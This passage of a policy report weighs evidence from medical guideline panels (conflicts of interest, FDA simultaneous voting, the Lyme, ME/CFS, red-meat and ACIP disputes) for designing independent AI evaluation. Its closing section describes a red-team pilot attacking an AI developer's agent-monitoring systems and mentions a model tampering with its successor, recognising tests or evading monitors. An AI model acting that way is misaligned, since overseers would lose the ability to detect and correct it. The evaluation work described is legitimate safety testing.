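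A 20% rate of checking would also be too low for AI evaluators. An audit team in Gujarat could cover up to 15 plants a year. If each plant has a 20% chance of a check, a team with 15 plants has about a 4% chance of going the whole year without one. An AI evaluator that publishes three reports a year would have a 51% chance. With so few reports, it would be reasonable to check all of the most important ones.

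The central pool is harder to transfer to AI evaluation. It removed the auditors' financial dependence on the plants, but an evaluator like METR depends on developers for access. Gujarat's auditors already had access because the law required plants to submit to an audit. An AI scheme that copied only the payment rules would lack the compulsory access that was in place during the experiment.

Accurate reports would not necessarily make developers more careful, either. In Gujarat, the plants that reduced their pollution were the ones most likely to be closed or lose their electricity. If a bad verdict on an AI model has no such consequence, the experiment gives reason to expect more honest evaluators, but much less reason to expect safer models.

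## What studies of real panels found about conflicts and votes

Researchers can't randomly assign drug company payments to members of real panels, so they compare members who have industry ties with members who don't, or votes before and after a rule change. These comparisons are weaker evidence than experiments, but they cover real decisions by the people who normally make them.

### How common conflicts are and how often they go undeclared

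*Prevalence of financial conflicts of interest among panel members* (Neuman, Korenstein and colleagues, 2011) examined 14 American and Canadian guidelines on diabetes and high cholesterol. People with financial ties to makers of the relevant drugs filled 150 of the 288 panel places, or 52%. Of those who declared ties, only 7% had research funding alone; the rest had taken fees or held shares. Half of the 12 chairs had ties. Conflicts were rarer on government-sponsored panels (16%) than on other panels (69%), but most of the government panels published no declarations. Among panels that did publish them, the gap was smaller, with conflicts at 46% on government panels and 72% on others.

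Eight (11%) of the 73 members who declared that they had no conflicts in fact had at least one. Neuman and colleagues found these conflicts by searching the members' publications and then the web, so they would have missed any payment that nobody had written about.

Other studies report similar or higher rates. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* (Bindslev, Schroll and colleagues, 2013) found that 53% of the people who wrote 45 Danish guidelines had conflicts of interest, yet only one guideline included a conflict of interest statement. *Ensuring the integrity of clinical practice guidelines* (Lenzer, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) cites a 2012 survey in which 71% of committee chairs and 90.5% of co-chairs had financial conflicts. Lenzer and colleagues worry most about chairs, because a chair often chooses or approves the other members and so has the best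 opportunity for the committee stacking that WHO warns about.

Organisations that write clinical guidelines often break their own conflict-of-interest rules. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2016) covers 41 organisations that said most committee members must be free of conflicts. Twenty-five of them had issued a guideline in which most members disclosed industry ties. Only about half of the guidelines in that sample carried disclosure statements, about the same share that studies in 2004 and 2010 had found (Bastian, *Nondisclosure of Financial Interest in Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, 2016).

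Since 2013, US law has required makers of drugs and medical devices to report their payments to doctors, which appear in a public database called Open Payments. Researchers can compare what panel members declare with what companies report paying them. *Financial Disclosures Reported by Industry Among Authors* (Nguyen, Joly-Chevrier and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison for 24 guidelines from the American Academy of Ophthalmology. Guideline authors had declared no financial interests in 149 cases, but the database listed payments in 81 of these (54%). Six of the 30 chairs and co-chairs had declared interests, while the database listed payments to 21.

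The 54% figure somewhat overstates the problem. The median total was only $332, though the largest was nearly $80,000. Nguyen and colleagues also counted each author once per guideline. One nine-member panel on corneal diseases wrote six of the guidelines and accounts for 39 of the 81 undeclared cases. The database can also contain errors, such as listing payments that a doctor turned down.

*Evaluation of Financial Conflicts of Interest and Quality of Evidence* found better disclosure in the American Diabetes Association's 2021 guideline, where only one author failed to declare a tie from the year before publication. In that year, 32% of the guideline's authors had ties, but over three years more than half did. A short look-back period can therefore make a panel seem much more independent than it is, which is a further reason to add past jobs to the AEF-1 checklist.

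Patient members can have industry ties as well. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, note that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has paid more attention to its scientific advisers than to patient and consumer representatives who are active in advocacy groups that drug companies fund.

Conflicts are common on panels partly because industry pays so many doctors. Van Beersel Krejčíková, Korfitsen and colleagues (2026) report in *Non-financial conflicts of interest in medicine* that 57% of US physicians received at least one payment between 2013 and 2022, ranging from 36% of general practitioners to 74% of haematologists and oncologists. About a quarter of doctors even in cancer care therefore received nothing. Lenzer and colleagues argue that there are enough unconflicted experts to fill panels,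 and for most subjects these figures support them. It is less certain that the unpaid quarter in cancer care includes the people who know a new drug best.

### Whether conflicts change conclusions

*Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) pooled studies of how often documents with and without financial conflicts favoured a drug or device. It reports the comparison as a relative risk, where 1 means the two groups were favourable equally often and a value above 1 means the group with conflicts was favourable more often.

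| Comparison | Data | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | 86 guidelines | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee decisions | 629 reports | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Votes of individual committee members | 17,816 votes | 1.14 | 1.07 to 1.21 |
| Guidelines, committee reports, opinion pieces and narrative reviews together | 13 studies | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

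If 42% of guidelines without conflicts favour a drug, a relative risk of 1.26 means that 53% of guidelines with conflicts do. The interval runs from 39% to 71%. It includes a relative risk of 1, so the data neither show nor rule out that conflicts make no difference. Eighty-six guidelines are too few to tell a slight decrease from a large increase, and most of the interval is on the side of an increase. To show that conflicts are harmless, a study would need a narrow interval around 1, such as 0.97 to 1.03.

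The two intervals that exclude 1 also have weaknesses. Votes at the same meeting concern the same drug and follow the same discussion, so the 17,816 votes hold less information than the same number of independent votes would. The analysis of all four types of document was not part of the original plan.

Nejstgaard and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low to very low under GRADE. In 15 of their 21 studies, the documents with and without conflicts could have differed in other ways, such as the drugs or patients they covered. Eleven of the studies relied on authors' own disclosures, so they probably counted some documents with conflicted authors as free of conflicts and thus understated the effect.

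The individual votes of conflicted members seem to explain only part of the difference between committees. Suppose 12 members vote independently, and those without ties favour approval 60% of the time. A relative risk of 1.14 raises this to 68% for members with ties. If three of the 12 have ties, the chance of at least seven votes for approval rises from about 67% to 72%, a relative risk of 1.08, compared with the pooled estimate of 1.20 for whole committees. The gap may exist because conflicted members persuade their colleagues, or because committees with more conflicts reviewed better drugs. It could also be due to chance, since the interval for committees includes 1.08. If persuasion is the reason, the AHA/ACC rule, which removes only the conflicted member's vote, would leave more than half of the effect.

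### Money, knowledge and prior opinion

Panel members with industry ties differ from other members in more than their income. Companies hire experts who know a type of drug well, and they probably prefer those who already think highly of it. A member with ties may therefore vote for approval because of the money, better knowledge of the drug, or an opinion formed before any payment. This is an example of confounding, where another difference between two groups could explain their different results. Comparing votes on the same drug removes differences between drugs, but the members may still differ in their knowledge and prior opinions.

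Comparing members by which companies they have ties to can help separate these explanations. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, studied 1,379 members of the outside expert committees that advise the FDA on drugs. Members whose only ties were to the company seeking approval were more likely to vote in its favour than members with no ties. Members with ties to both that company and its competitors showed no clear bias towards it. If expertise explained the votes, members with ties to several companies should have favoured the drug too, so loyalty to one company is a better explanation. Prior opinion is harder to exclude, since some experts may work for only one company because they admire its drug.

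*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found that members with conflicts under the FDA's narrow definition were slightly more likely to vote for approval, while members with conflicts under a broader definition were significantly less likely to. The broader definition may include more people with ties to competitors, who could gain from a rejection. The pooled figure of 1.14 is therefore best read as an average over different kinds of ties. Cooper and Golec found stronger evidence that votes depend on members' characteristics, such as their level of expertise, than that they depend on conflicts.

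The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If payments cause the bias, making members end their ties helps. If companies mostly pay people who already agree with them, a member who sells their shares will vote the same way afterwards, and the panel needs members with other views. Lenzer and colleagues suggest asking panel members to declare their beliefs about a treatment when they are nominated and again when the panel finishes. Comparing the two declarations would also show whether the discussion had changed anyone's mind.

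There is much less evidence on intellectual conflicts. Nejstgaard and colleagues found only one study of a non-financial interest, which covered 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening. Panels that included a radiologist were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening, but the interval for that ratio, 0.92 to 4.77, includes no difference. Radiologists also earn money from screening, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of belief. Six years later, Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues reported that the evidence was still limited and that other researchers had rarely repeated the existing studies.

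Lenzer and colleagues argue that financial conflicts deserve stricter rules because, unlike opinions, they nearly always bias judgments in the same direction. But opinions can't balance one another when all of a panel's members come from one specialty, or when everyone on an AI evaluation team joined because they fear the same risk.

### The FDA's change to simultaneous voting

The FDA's committees provide the best evidence on voting because the agency publishes their transcripts and changed their voting method in August 2007. Before then, members announced and explained their votes one after another. Since then, they have voted at the same time, usually by pressing a button, and explained their votes after seeing the result. The FDA rejects secret ballots in its guidance because the public should be able to connect each opinion with the expert who holds it.

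*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compares 563 meetings held between 1999 and 2016. The share of questions that ended in a unanimous vote fell from 45% to 26%, or to 32% after adjustment for differences in the products, questions and committee members. Urfalino and Costa (2015) had already argued, in *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees*, that people underestimated the effect of ending oral votes.

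Herding is one explanation, since later voters can no longer follow earlier ones. In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord (2019) used the change to estimate how much herding there had been. Their statistical model, outlined in a poster for the paper, assumes that some members vote only on their own assessment while others also consider the votes already cast. About half of the members were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. Only 9% of the votes cast in turn were herding, because a willing follower often agrees with the earlier voters anyway. Herding on real committees is therefore a moderate problem, much less severe than in the simplest theoretical models of cascades.

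Better discussion is another possible explanation for the fall in unanimity. Members who know they won't see anyone else's vote have more reason to find out beforehand what their colleagues think. After 2007, the share of questions that members addressed to one another rose from 8.0% to 9.9%, and speaking time became more equal. The transcripts also covered a wider range of subjects, which statistically accounts for about half of the fall in unanimity, according to *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*. This last result is less solid than the others. The paper measures range by how widely the words in a transcript differ in meaning, and that measure rose by only about 3% on average. A discussion can also cover more subjects without becoming more useful.

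Early speakers can influence a panel's votes even when members vote simultaneously. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examines split votes on an FDA panel for heart devices between 1997 and 2005. Members who spoke later in the discussion were more likely to end up in the minority, whether the panel voted in turn or all at once. One possible reason is that early speakers win over their colleagues before the others can speak. Collecting private ratings before the discussion, as Raine's groups did, would at least record members' initial views.

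**Were the decisions better?** Of the drugs that the committees recommended and the FDA approved, six of the 70 from before the change later left the market for safety or effectiveness reasons, compared with five of the 145 from after it. Among those approved without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious safety warning, 14 of 43 from before the change later received one, compared with six of 68 from after it. The committees recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after, so they had not simply become stricter.

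These figures are encouraging, but they don't prove that the new voting method made the committees more accurate. The later drugs had been on the market for less time. When the analysis adjusts for this, the fall in boxed warnings is still large, but the fall in withdrawals could be due to chance. All the committees changed their voting method at the same time, so there was no control group, and the FDA was also tightening its rules on conflicts in those years. No one can count the good drugs that committees rejected, because those drugs rarely reached patients. Even so, simultaneous voting takes almost no money or effort, so moderate evidence is enough to justify it.

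The same transcripts give some support for hearing from experts with conflicts, though not for giving them a vote. Discussions covered a wider range of subjects when the total value of the committee's conflicts was higher. The FDA lets people with significant conflicts serve when it needs their expertise, so these members may know things the others don't.

### How often the FDA follows its committees

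The FDA doesn't have to follow a committee's advice, but it usually does. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* reports that the agency agreed with 81.8% of majority recommendations and 97.4% of unanimous ones. When committees recommended approving a new drug, the FDA went against them in 18 of 233 cases, or about 8%.

High agreement between the votes and the FDA's decisions doesn't show that the votes changed those decisions. FDA staff and committee members study the same trial results, and the staff choose the questions and write part of the briefing material, so the two groups would often reach the same conclusion without a vote. The FDA may also agree more often with unanimous votes because the evidence in those cases is clearer. Before 2007, some of the unanimity came from members following each other's votes, which made those votes weaker evidence than they looked.

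### When the sponsor must approve the guideline

Most research on conflicts concerns panel members, but a medical society can also influence a guideline after the panel has finished. *Approval processes in evidence-based clinical practice guidelines sponsored by medical specialty societies* (Sonis and Chen, 2020) covered 36 American specialty societies that produce evidence-based guidelines. In 27 (75%), the board or another governing body had to approve a guideline before publication, and none of these societies stated its criteria. A society represents its members as well as their patients, and a guideline advising against a common procedure could cost those members money.

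Sonis and Chen found no specific evidence that this had distorted a guideline. Such evidence would be hard to get, because a panel that expects its board to object may soften a recommendation before the board sees it. Societies also have good reason to check what appears under their name, because panels can make serious mistakes.

A few organisations check guidelines without controlling their conclusions. Two let the board judge only whether the panel followed the agreed methods. The North American Spine Society accepts edits only if the weight of the evidence supports them. At WHO, a separate review committee that includes outside experts checks the methods. Any of these approaches would suit an AI evaluation consortium whose member organisations want to approve a joint verdict before it is published. OpenAI's power to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol was a more serious problem, because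 OpenAI was also the company being evaluated.

### How far this evidence applies to AI evaluators

The studies of conflicts mostly compare panel members who have ties to a company with members who have none, so they are relevant to an AI evaluator who owns shares in a developer or is discussing a job there. They provide very little evidence about an organisation that depends on the developer for access, because everyone on the team is affected and there are no unaffected colleagues to compare them with. Pham-Kanter's result suggests that an evaluator who relies on one developer could be more biased than one who works with several. That may not apply to AI, however, because several drug companies compete for the same expert's advice, whereas an AI evaluator may need the goodwill of every leading developer at once.

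The voting studies apply more directly, because an FDA committee and an AI consortium both ask experts to discuss complicated evidence and then answer a specific question. The results are less useful for a small team that never votes.

Researchers won't be able to repeat the research on conflicts with verdicts on AI models for a long time, because there are too few verdicts. Suppose evaluators without conflicts found 65% of models safe enough and evaluators with conflicts found 78%, a relative risk of 1.20. Researchers would need about 375 verdicts, half from each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. METR's 15 model evaluation reports are far too few. Until there are enough, a lack of statistical evidence that conflicts bias AI evaluations will mostly reflect the small number of evaluations.

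Evaluation bodies can start collecting the data needed for similar studies now. The FDA studies were possible because the agency recorded each member's interests, statements and vote, and because later withdrawals and boxed warnings showed which approvals had been mistakes. A consortium could keep the same records, confidentially where necessary, and record any serious incident involving a model it had judged safe. Undeclared ties would be harder to find, since Open Payments covers only the medical industry.

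## Medical panels whose authority was challenged: five cases

Five disputes since 2006 show what happens when people refuse to accept a panel's verdict. Payment records and vote counts show how panels usually behave, but they reveal little about such refusals. The disputes show which rules held up when challenged, and what people did when no rule covered their situation. They became well known because something went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often panels fail.

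### Blood pressure: five dissenters publish their own paper

American doctors used to aim for a systolic blood pressure (the higher number in a reading) below 140 in most patients. In 2014 the Eighth Joint National Committee, an expert panel on hypertension, relaxed the target to below 150 for people aged 60 or over. *Relationship of Blood Pressure With Mortality and Cardiovascular Events Among Hypertensive Patients* quotes the majority's view that aiming below 140 in this group "provides no additional benefit". Five of the 17 members disagreed.

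The majority had published in *JAMA*, and the five dissenters made their case in another journal. In *Evidence Supporting a Systolic Blood Pressure Goal of Less Than 150 mmHg*, Wright, Fine and colleagues (2014) argued for keeping the target of 140 mmHg in patients over 60 who had neither diabetes nor chronic kidney disease. They warned that raising it to 150 would put many high-risk older people in more danger, including black patients and people with heart disease, and could undo progress against stroke. Raymond Townsend, who co-wrote the guideline, told I.M. Matters (*For hypertension, how low to go?*, 2014) that the dissenters had never been comfortable with 150, but that it was the most appropriate choice given the randomised trials.

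Both sides reviewed the same trials and disagreed largely about the burden of proof. The majority wanted trial evidence before asking older patients to take more drugs, while the minority wanted good evidence before giving up a target that doctors already used. AI evaluators must also decide where the burden of proof lies when their tests neither reveal a danger nor rule it out.

Later evidence didn't settle the matter. The SPRINT trial compared blood pressure targets below 120 and below 140. *Hypertension in older adults* notes that the investigators stopped it early because patients with the lower target were doing better, and that even frail older patients benefited. That counts against the majority's reasoning, but the trial didn't compare 140 with 150. According to *What should the blood pressure treatment goal be in adults with hypertension*, several other guidelines from 2011 to 2015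 kept 140 for people under 80. But NEJM Journal Watch pointed out that a 2017 guideline took an approach similar to the majority's.

The minority statement was useful whether or not it was right. A doctor treating a 65-year-old with heart disease could see that the experts had split, why, and which patients would bear the risk if the majority was wrong. The statement also caused some confusion, since doctors now had two targets from members of one panel. The dissenters could publish because the trials were public and a journal accepted their paper, not because of any panel rule.

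### Lyme disease: an antitrust investigation of a guideline

In 2006 the Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA) issued a guideline on Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection. The guideline did not recognise chronic Lyme disease as a condition and advised against treating it with long courses of antibiotics. Within weeks Connecticut's attorney general, Richard Blumenthal, opened an antitrust investigation. Blumenthal is now a senator and co-sponsored the 2025 bill on compulsory AI testing.

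Medical guidelines seem an odd target for antitrust law, which forbids competitors to combine to restrict trade. According to The Newtown Bee's *Blumenthal Investigating IDSA's Lyme Disease Guidelines*, Blumenthal argued that strict recommendations could support insurers' decisions to deny coverage and leave patients with fewer options. On this argument, doctors who treated chronic Lyme disease would lose business to those who didn't. Pollack and Collyer, in *Ticked Off*, explain that the investigation examined how the society had developed the guideline, not the science behind it. They trace the legal basis to 1975, when the Supreme Court struck down lawyers' minimum fee schedules and so confirmed that antitrust law applies to the professions. Antitrust lawyers told Coyle (2007), in *Antitrust Scrutiny of Lyme Guidelines*, that other medical societies should be on alert.

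The two sides settled on 30 April 2008 and described the result differently. *Attorney General's Investigation Reveals Flawed Lyme Disease Guideline Process* (2008), from the Connecticut Attorney General's Office, announced "serious flaws" in the process. According to MDedge's *Update on "The Lyme Wars"*, Blumenthal said that several of the most powerful panel members had undisclosed financial interests and that the panel had ignored or played down opposing evidence. IDSA's *Agreement ends investigation* (2008) stressed that no court had made any findings and that the society paid no fine and remained free to write guidelines as it saw fit.

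IDSA agreed to convene a new panel to review the guideline, which stayed in force during the review. An ombudsman screened the candidates for conflicts of interest and oversaw the process, and the panel heard evidence at a public hearing in July 2009. That day, the office of Connecticut Attorney General Blumenthal said the hearing should set the standard for fairness in medical guidelines (*Attorney General Says Today's IDSA Hearing Should Set Standard*, 2009). Six months later, Blumenthal wrote to the society with concerns that it was breaking the agreement (Borsuk, 2010, *Blumenthal says group not complying with Lyme disease agreement*). In April 2010, the new panel upheld the guideline's recommendations. His office replied that it would examine whether the review had met the terms of the settlement.

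The outcome suggests that the original panel's alleged conflicts had not changed its conclusions much, though the second panel came from the same profession and may have shared its assumptions. Partly because of poor records, the society spent more than three years under investigation or review over a guideline that it didn't have to change. Blumenthal would have had much less to investigate if the society had disclosed its panel's interests and answered the opposing evidence in writing.

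The case never reached a court, so nobody knows whether the antitrust theory would have succeeded. An AI evaluation consortium should still take the risk seriously, because its members compete for the same work. If they agreed on a standard that excluded a rival's testing method, or jointly refused to test for a developer that rejected their terms, the rival or developer could allege a boycott. A consortium can reduce the risk by publishing its criteria, hearing from those a standard would exclude, and recording the technical reason for each exclusion. The risk is greater when developers help write a standard, because they also compete with the companies that will have to meet it.

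### ME/CFS: a finished guideline held back

ME/CFS (myalgic encephalomyelitis or chronic fatigue syndrome) is a disabling long-term illness with poorly understood causes. NICE's 2007 guideline recommended graded exercise therapy, in which patients increase their activity step by step. Many patients said the therapy made them worse. According to a NICE chronology, NICE defeated a court challenge to the guideline in 2009 and announced in 2017 that it would update the guideline.

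The November 2020 draft dropped graded exercise therapy and limited cognitive behavioural therapy to a supporting role. It drew so many comments that NICE moved publication from April to 18 August 2021, according to ME Research UK's *NICE guideline review timeline*. NICE sent the final text to interested organisations under embargo on 4 August. Three committee members resigned before the planned publication date. NICE paused publication on the afternoon of 17 August, less than 12 hours before the scheduled time by Salisbury's account.

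NICE said that the committee had followed its methods "to the letter", but it worried that doctors and the health service might not carry out recommendations they didn't support. *A test of NICE's resolve*, published by pharmaphorum, reports that patient advocates believed two medical royal colleges and NHS England had threatened not to implement the guideline, while some clinicians thought political pressure had outweighed the science. Medical Independent's *Evidence-based medicine is not about consensus* (2021) called the pause misjudged.

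NICE then held a round table in October with an independent chair, patient groups, professional societies, NHS England and members of the committee. The NICE minutes show that participants still disagreed about what clinics were doing. Some said they were still seeing patients seriously harmed by fixed increases in exercise. NICE offered to clarify which kind of exercise therapy it was advising against and to review the guideline's wording on specialist teams. It published the guideline on 29 October, about ten weeks late, and still advised against graded exercise therapy.

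The committee's main conclusion survived, but only after NICE had reopened the finished guideline for the organisations that most opposed it. NICE had a practical reason, since a guideline helps patients only if clinicians follow it, but this approach lets organisations gain a second hearing by threatening not to comply. I think NICE should have held the round table before the committee finished, when every side could still have submitted evidence on equal terms. AI developers also usually see a verdict before the public does, and an evaluator can protect itself by deciding in advance what a late objection may change, such as factual errors or confidential details.

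The case also tested NICE's conflict-of-interest rules. One committee member, who worked for a patient charity, explained in the ME Association's *MEA statement re the development of the new NICE guideline on ME/CFS* (2021) that it had become hard to do that job while serving on the committee. The charity expected the member to comment on the two therapies the committee was judging, which NICE regarded as a conflict of interest. The rule was reasonable, but it is hardest on pat
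representatives, because committees often want them for their public advocacy. A researcher who writes regularly about AI risk would face the same choice between commenting publicly and serving on a panel.

### Red meat: a recorded split and an old grant

In October 2019 an international group called NutriRECS advised adults to keep eating as much red and processed meat as they already did. The group based this advice on four systematic reviews of health effects and a fifth on people's preferences (Johnston, Zeraatkar and colleagues, 2019, *Unprocessed red meat and processed meat consumption*). It rated its recommendation weak and the evidence low in certainty, and stated that it had left out animal welfare and the environment.

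Potts reports in *New Guidelines Challenge Current Red Meat Recommendations* that both votes were 11 to 3, and that the three wanted a weak recommendation to eat less. The majority accepted that cutting down might lower the risk of cancer and heart disease, but judged that for most people this probably didn't outweigh the loss of enjoyment and the effort of changing their habits. At least one review co-author, John Sievenpiper, objected publicly. He said that the leaders had played up the low certainty of the evidence, and that the associations in the data supported eating less meat. His comments appeared in a collection of reactions from the True Health Initiative, a group that opposed the advice.

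A dispute about money followed. The panel had claimed strict limits on conflicts of interest, and its leader, Bradley Johnston, had declared none for the previous three years. *What's the Problem with Nutrition Research?* (CarbSanity, 2020) quotes the *New York Times* on a similar study from December 2016, which had Johnston as senior author and tried to discredit advice to eat less sugar. The International Life Sciences Institute, a trade group that depends largely on food and agriculture companies, had paid for that study. Johnston replied that the money had arrived in 2015, before the period the disclosure form covered. The journal later issued a correction to add other research funding he had left out.

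A longer look-back period would have avoided much of this argument. The sugar study appeared 34 months before the meat guideline, well outside NICE's standard 12 months. It is hard to know whether the funding influenced the advice, because Johnston applied GRADE strictly to both sugar and meat and found the evidence weak each time. Someone who sincerely believes in that method would reach both conclusions without any payment.

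That makes the choice of method more important than the grant. Few people will follow an assigned diet for decades, so most evidence on diet is observational, which GRADE rates low from the start. According to CrossFit's *Backlash Over Meat Dietary Recommendations Raises Questions About Corporate Ties*, the nutrition researcher Frank Hu objected that the same approach would have undermined advice on second-hand smoke, air pollution and trans fats. A panel's standard of proof partly determines its verdict, so an AI consortium should settle that standard before it sees the results, and should include people who favour different standards.

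### ACIP: a government replaces the whole panel

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines since 1964. Its advice has unusual legal force because, once the CDC's director adopts a recommendation, most health insurers must pay for the vaccine, and so must Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes.

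On 9 June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, removed all 17 members of the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines. In a newspaper article that his department reposted, he argued that the committee had "persistent conflicts of interest", that its working groups met behind closed doors, and that it had never recommended against a vaccine. He cited a 2000 congressional investigation that found the CDC had waived its conflict rules for every member. Four of the eight members who voted in 1997 on Rotashield, a rotavirus vaccine that its maker later withdrew, had ties to companies developing rival vaccines. A 2009 inspector general's report found omissions in 97% of members' disclosure forms.

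HHS (2025) also gave a political reason for the removals. The previous administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of them in 2024, and without the removals the new administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028.

Critics of the removals disputed both Kennedy's facts and his motive. Manatt's *Secretary Kennedy Fires, Quickly Renames CDC Vaccine Advisory Committee Members* notes that ACIP held open meetings, published the information it considered and posted members' conflicts of interest online. Former CDC director Tom Frieden said Kennedy was politicising the committee "under the guise of depoliticizing it", and the head of the American Public Health Association called the removals a coup, TechTarget reported.

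Kennedy's historical evidence is real, and earlier findings on undeclared ties make it plausible that some problems remained, but it is weak support for dismissing every member. The two official reports were 16 and 25 years old, and the article named no current member with a disqualifying tie. The lack of votes against vaccines also proves less than it seems to, because ACIP considers vaccines that the FDA has already approved. Nor did the committee always recommend routine use. It left vaccination against human papillomavirus to individual decisions for adults aged 27 to 45, according to the court ruling on the removals, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026).

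**The new committee.** Kennedy announced the first replacements two days after the removals. He said they had committed to demanding definitive data before making any new vaccine recommendation (Pharmacy Times, *Department of Health and Human Services Reconstitutes ACIP, Removing 17 Sitting Members*, 2025). HHS announced five more members in September. The new committee voted against flu vaccines that contain the preservative thimerosal, ended the routine recommendation for COVID vaccines, and voted 8 to 3 to let parents decide on hepatitis B vaccination when the mother tests negative. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11 without consulting the committee.

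Medical societies led by the American Academy of Pediatrics sued in July 2025, and in August the academy published its own vaccine schedule. Kennedy responded on social media that doctors who followed advice outside the CDC's list would lose their liability protection under federal law. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue joint recommendations, and several north-eastern states set up a similar group.

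On 16 March 2026, Judge Brian Murphy suspended 13 appointments to the committee, all the new committee's votes and the January schedule. The ruling is preliminary, but Murphy concluded that the societies would probably win. A federal law requires advisory committees to be "fairly balanced" in their points of view and in the functions they perform, and he found that only six of the 15 members at the time appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines. Choosing members had usually taken about two years and included an open call for candidates, while Kennedy's process had taken less than four months. The American College of Physicians' *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026) carried the societies' announcement of the ruling.

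The government appealed only the suspension of the appointments. In *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, Woodward and Zorn (2026) argued on its behalf that appointing a member harms nobody because ACIP only advises, and that judges shouldn't vet advisers one by one. Their argument about the remedy was stronger. Murphy had suspended four members whose experience he did not fault, and the committee no longer had a quorum, so it couldn't recommend any new vaccine. The medical groups replied that HHS itself had stalled for months, according to Law360's *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal*.

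The appeal judges also seemed uneasy at the hearing on 6 October. Chief Judge David Barron said it was hard to know what harm the suspension was meant to address (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). ACIP had not met since March and had cancelled two meetings. The judges will decide about the members, but the appeal does not cover the suspended votes or the January schedule.

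### Recording dissent or resigning

The number of members who disagreed is known for three of these panels. The table applies some of the thresholds that other panels use to those three counts. This assumes that everyone on the blood-pressure panel except the five dissenters supported the new target.

| Decision | Split | Two-thirds in favour (WHO) | More than 75% in favour (AHA/ACC) | Fewer than 20% opposed (sepsis panel's GRADE grid) |
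|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood-pressure target of 150 | 12 to 5 | Passes | Fails | Fails, 29% |
| Continue eating red meat | 11 to 3 | Passes | Passes | Fails, 21% |
| Individual decisions on hepatitis B vaccine | 8 to 3 | Passes | Fails | Fails, 27% |

All three would pass under WHO's rule and fail under the sepsis panel's, so a reader who knows how the votes split can apply a stricter standard than the panel did. The reader can't do this if dissenters resign before the vote. If the five blood-pressure dissenters had done so, the same recommendation would have passed 12 to 0 and looked like a consensus.

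But resigning can have more effect. Wright and colleagues explained their objections in detail, and the majority kept its target. NICE stopped a guideline it was about to publish shortly after the ME/CFS resignations, although pressure from the royal colleges may have mattered more. Members who think a verdict is dangerous may reasonably prefer to resign, since that could stop it.

Evaluation bodies can make that choice less stark by promising dissenters a minority statement before the work begins. The promise has to be in the contract with the developer as well as the evaluator's rules, because otherwise a confidentiality agreement could silence dissenters whether they stay or resign. Where secrecy rules out a full statement, a useful minimum is to publish how many members disagreed and what they would have recommended instead, as the red-meat panel did.

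### Capture by industry and control by government

The complaints about the Lyme disease and red meat panels concerned industry money or other private interests, which disclosure, recusal or review by a fresh panel can address. The replacement of ACIP's members exposed a danger that those remedies don't cover. Kennedy promised that the new members wouldn't work directly for the vaccine industry, but a panel can meet that condition and still consist of people whom a minister chose for their opinions or who know little about the subject.

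In both the Lyme and ACIP disputes, a government official attacked the panel over conflicts of interest, but the replacements were chosen differently. Blumenthal forced a review, but IDSA convened the new panel and an ombudsman screened it, and that panel upheld the guideline he had criticised. Kennedy chose the new ACIP members himself. An official who sincerely wants to remove bias can accept a panel that someone else selects, because the evidence may still lead it to the official's preferred answer.

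The government's defenders have a serious argument that voters cannot remove a committee as they can a government, and that an outgoing administration that appoints 13 of 17 members in one year limits what its successor can do. Staggered terms that let each administration replace a share of the members, removal only for a stated cause, and a list of candidates from outside bodies would each meet that objection better than replacing every member at once. None of these safeguards was strong enough to protect ACIP, and the balance requirement took nine months to have any effect.

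The academy and the states could publish rival schedules quickly because the evidence on vaccines is public. Their advice could not automatically trigger the federal insurance rules, which refer to ACIP by name. A law that made an AI model's release, or its developer's protection from lawsuits, depend on one official evaluation body would have the same weakness. Whoever appointed the body's members would control the legal result, and rival evaluators might not have access to the model.

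## What happened when evaluators were let inside AI companies

Much of the evidence about an AI model stays inside the company that built it, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators see some of it. In an embedded assessment, evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. Inspectors have long worked on site in banks, nuclear plants and meat factories.

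Earlier evaluations mostly tested the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this misses harm a model can do inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with the model that will replace it. Some risks also depend as much on the company's controls as on the model, for example on whether monitoring covers every place the model runs. The model may also recognise the final tests as tests.

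### The March pilot at Anthropic

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems took place at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR researcher, David Rein, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and restrict its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves). Anthropic gave Rein substantial access and made staff available for questions.

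Rein found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic fixed some of them, one within 24 hours. METR (2026) concluded that none of the weaknesses seriously undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published risk report. Rein expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a highly misaligned model within days or weeks, but not every attack.

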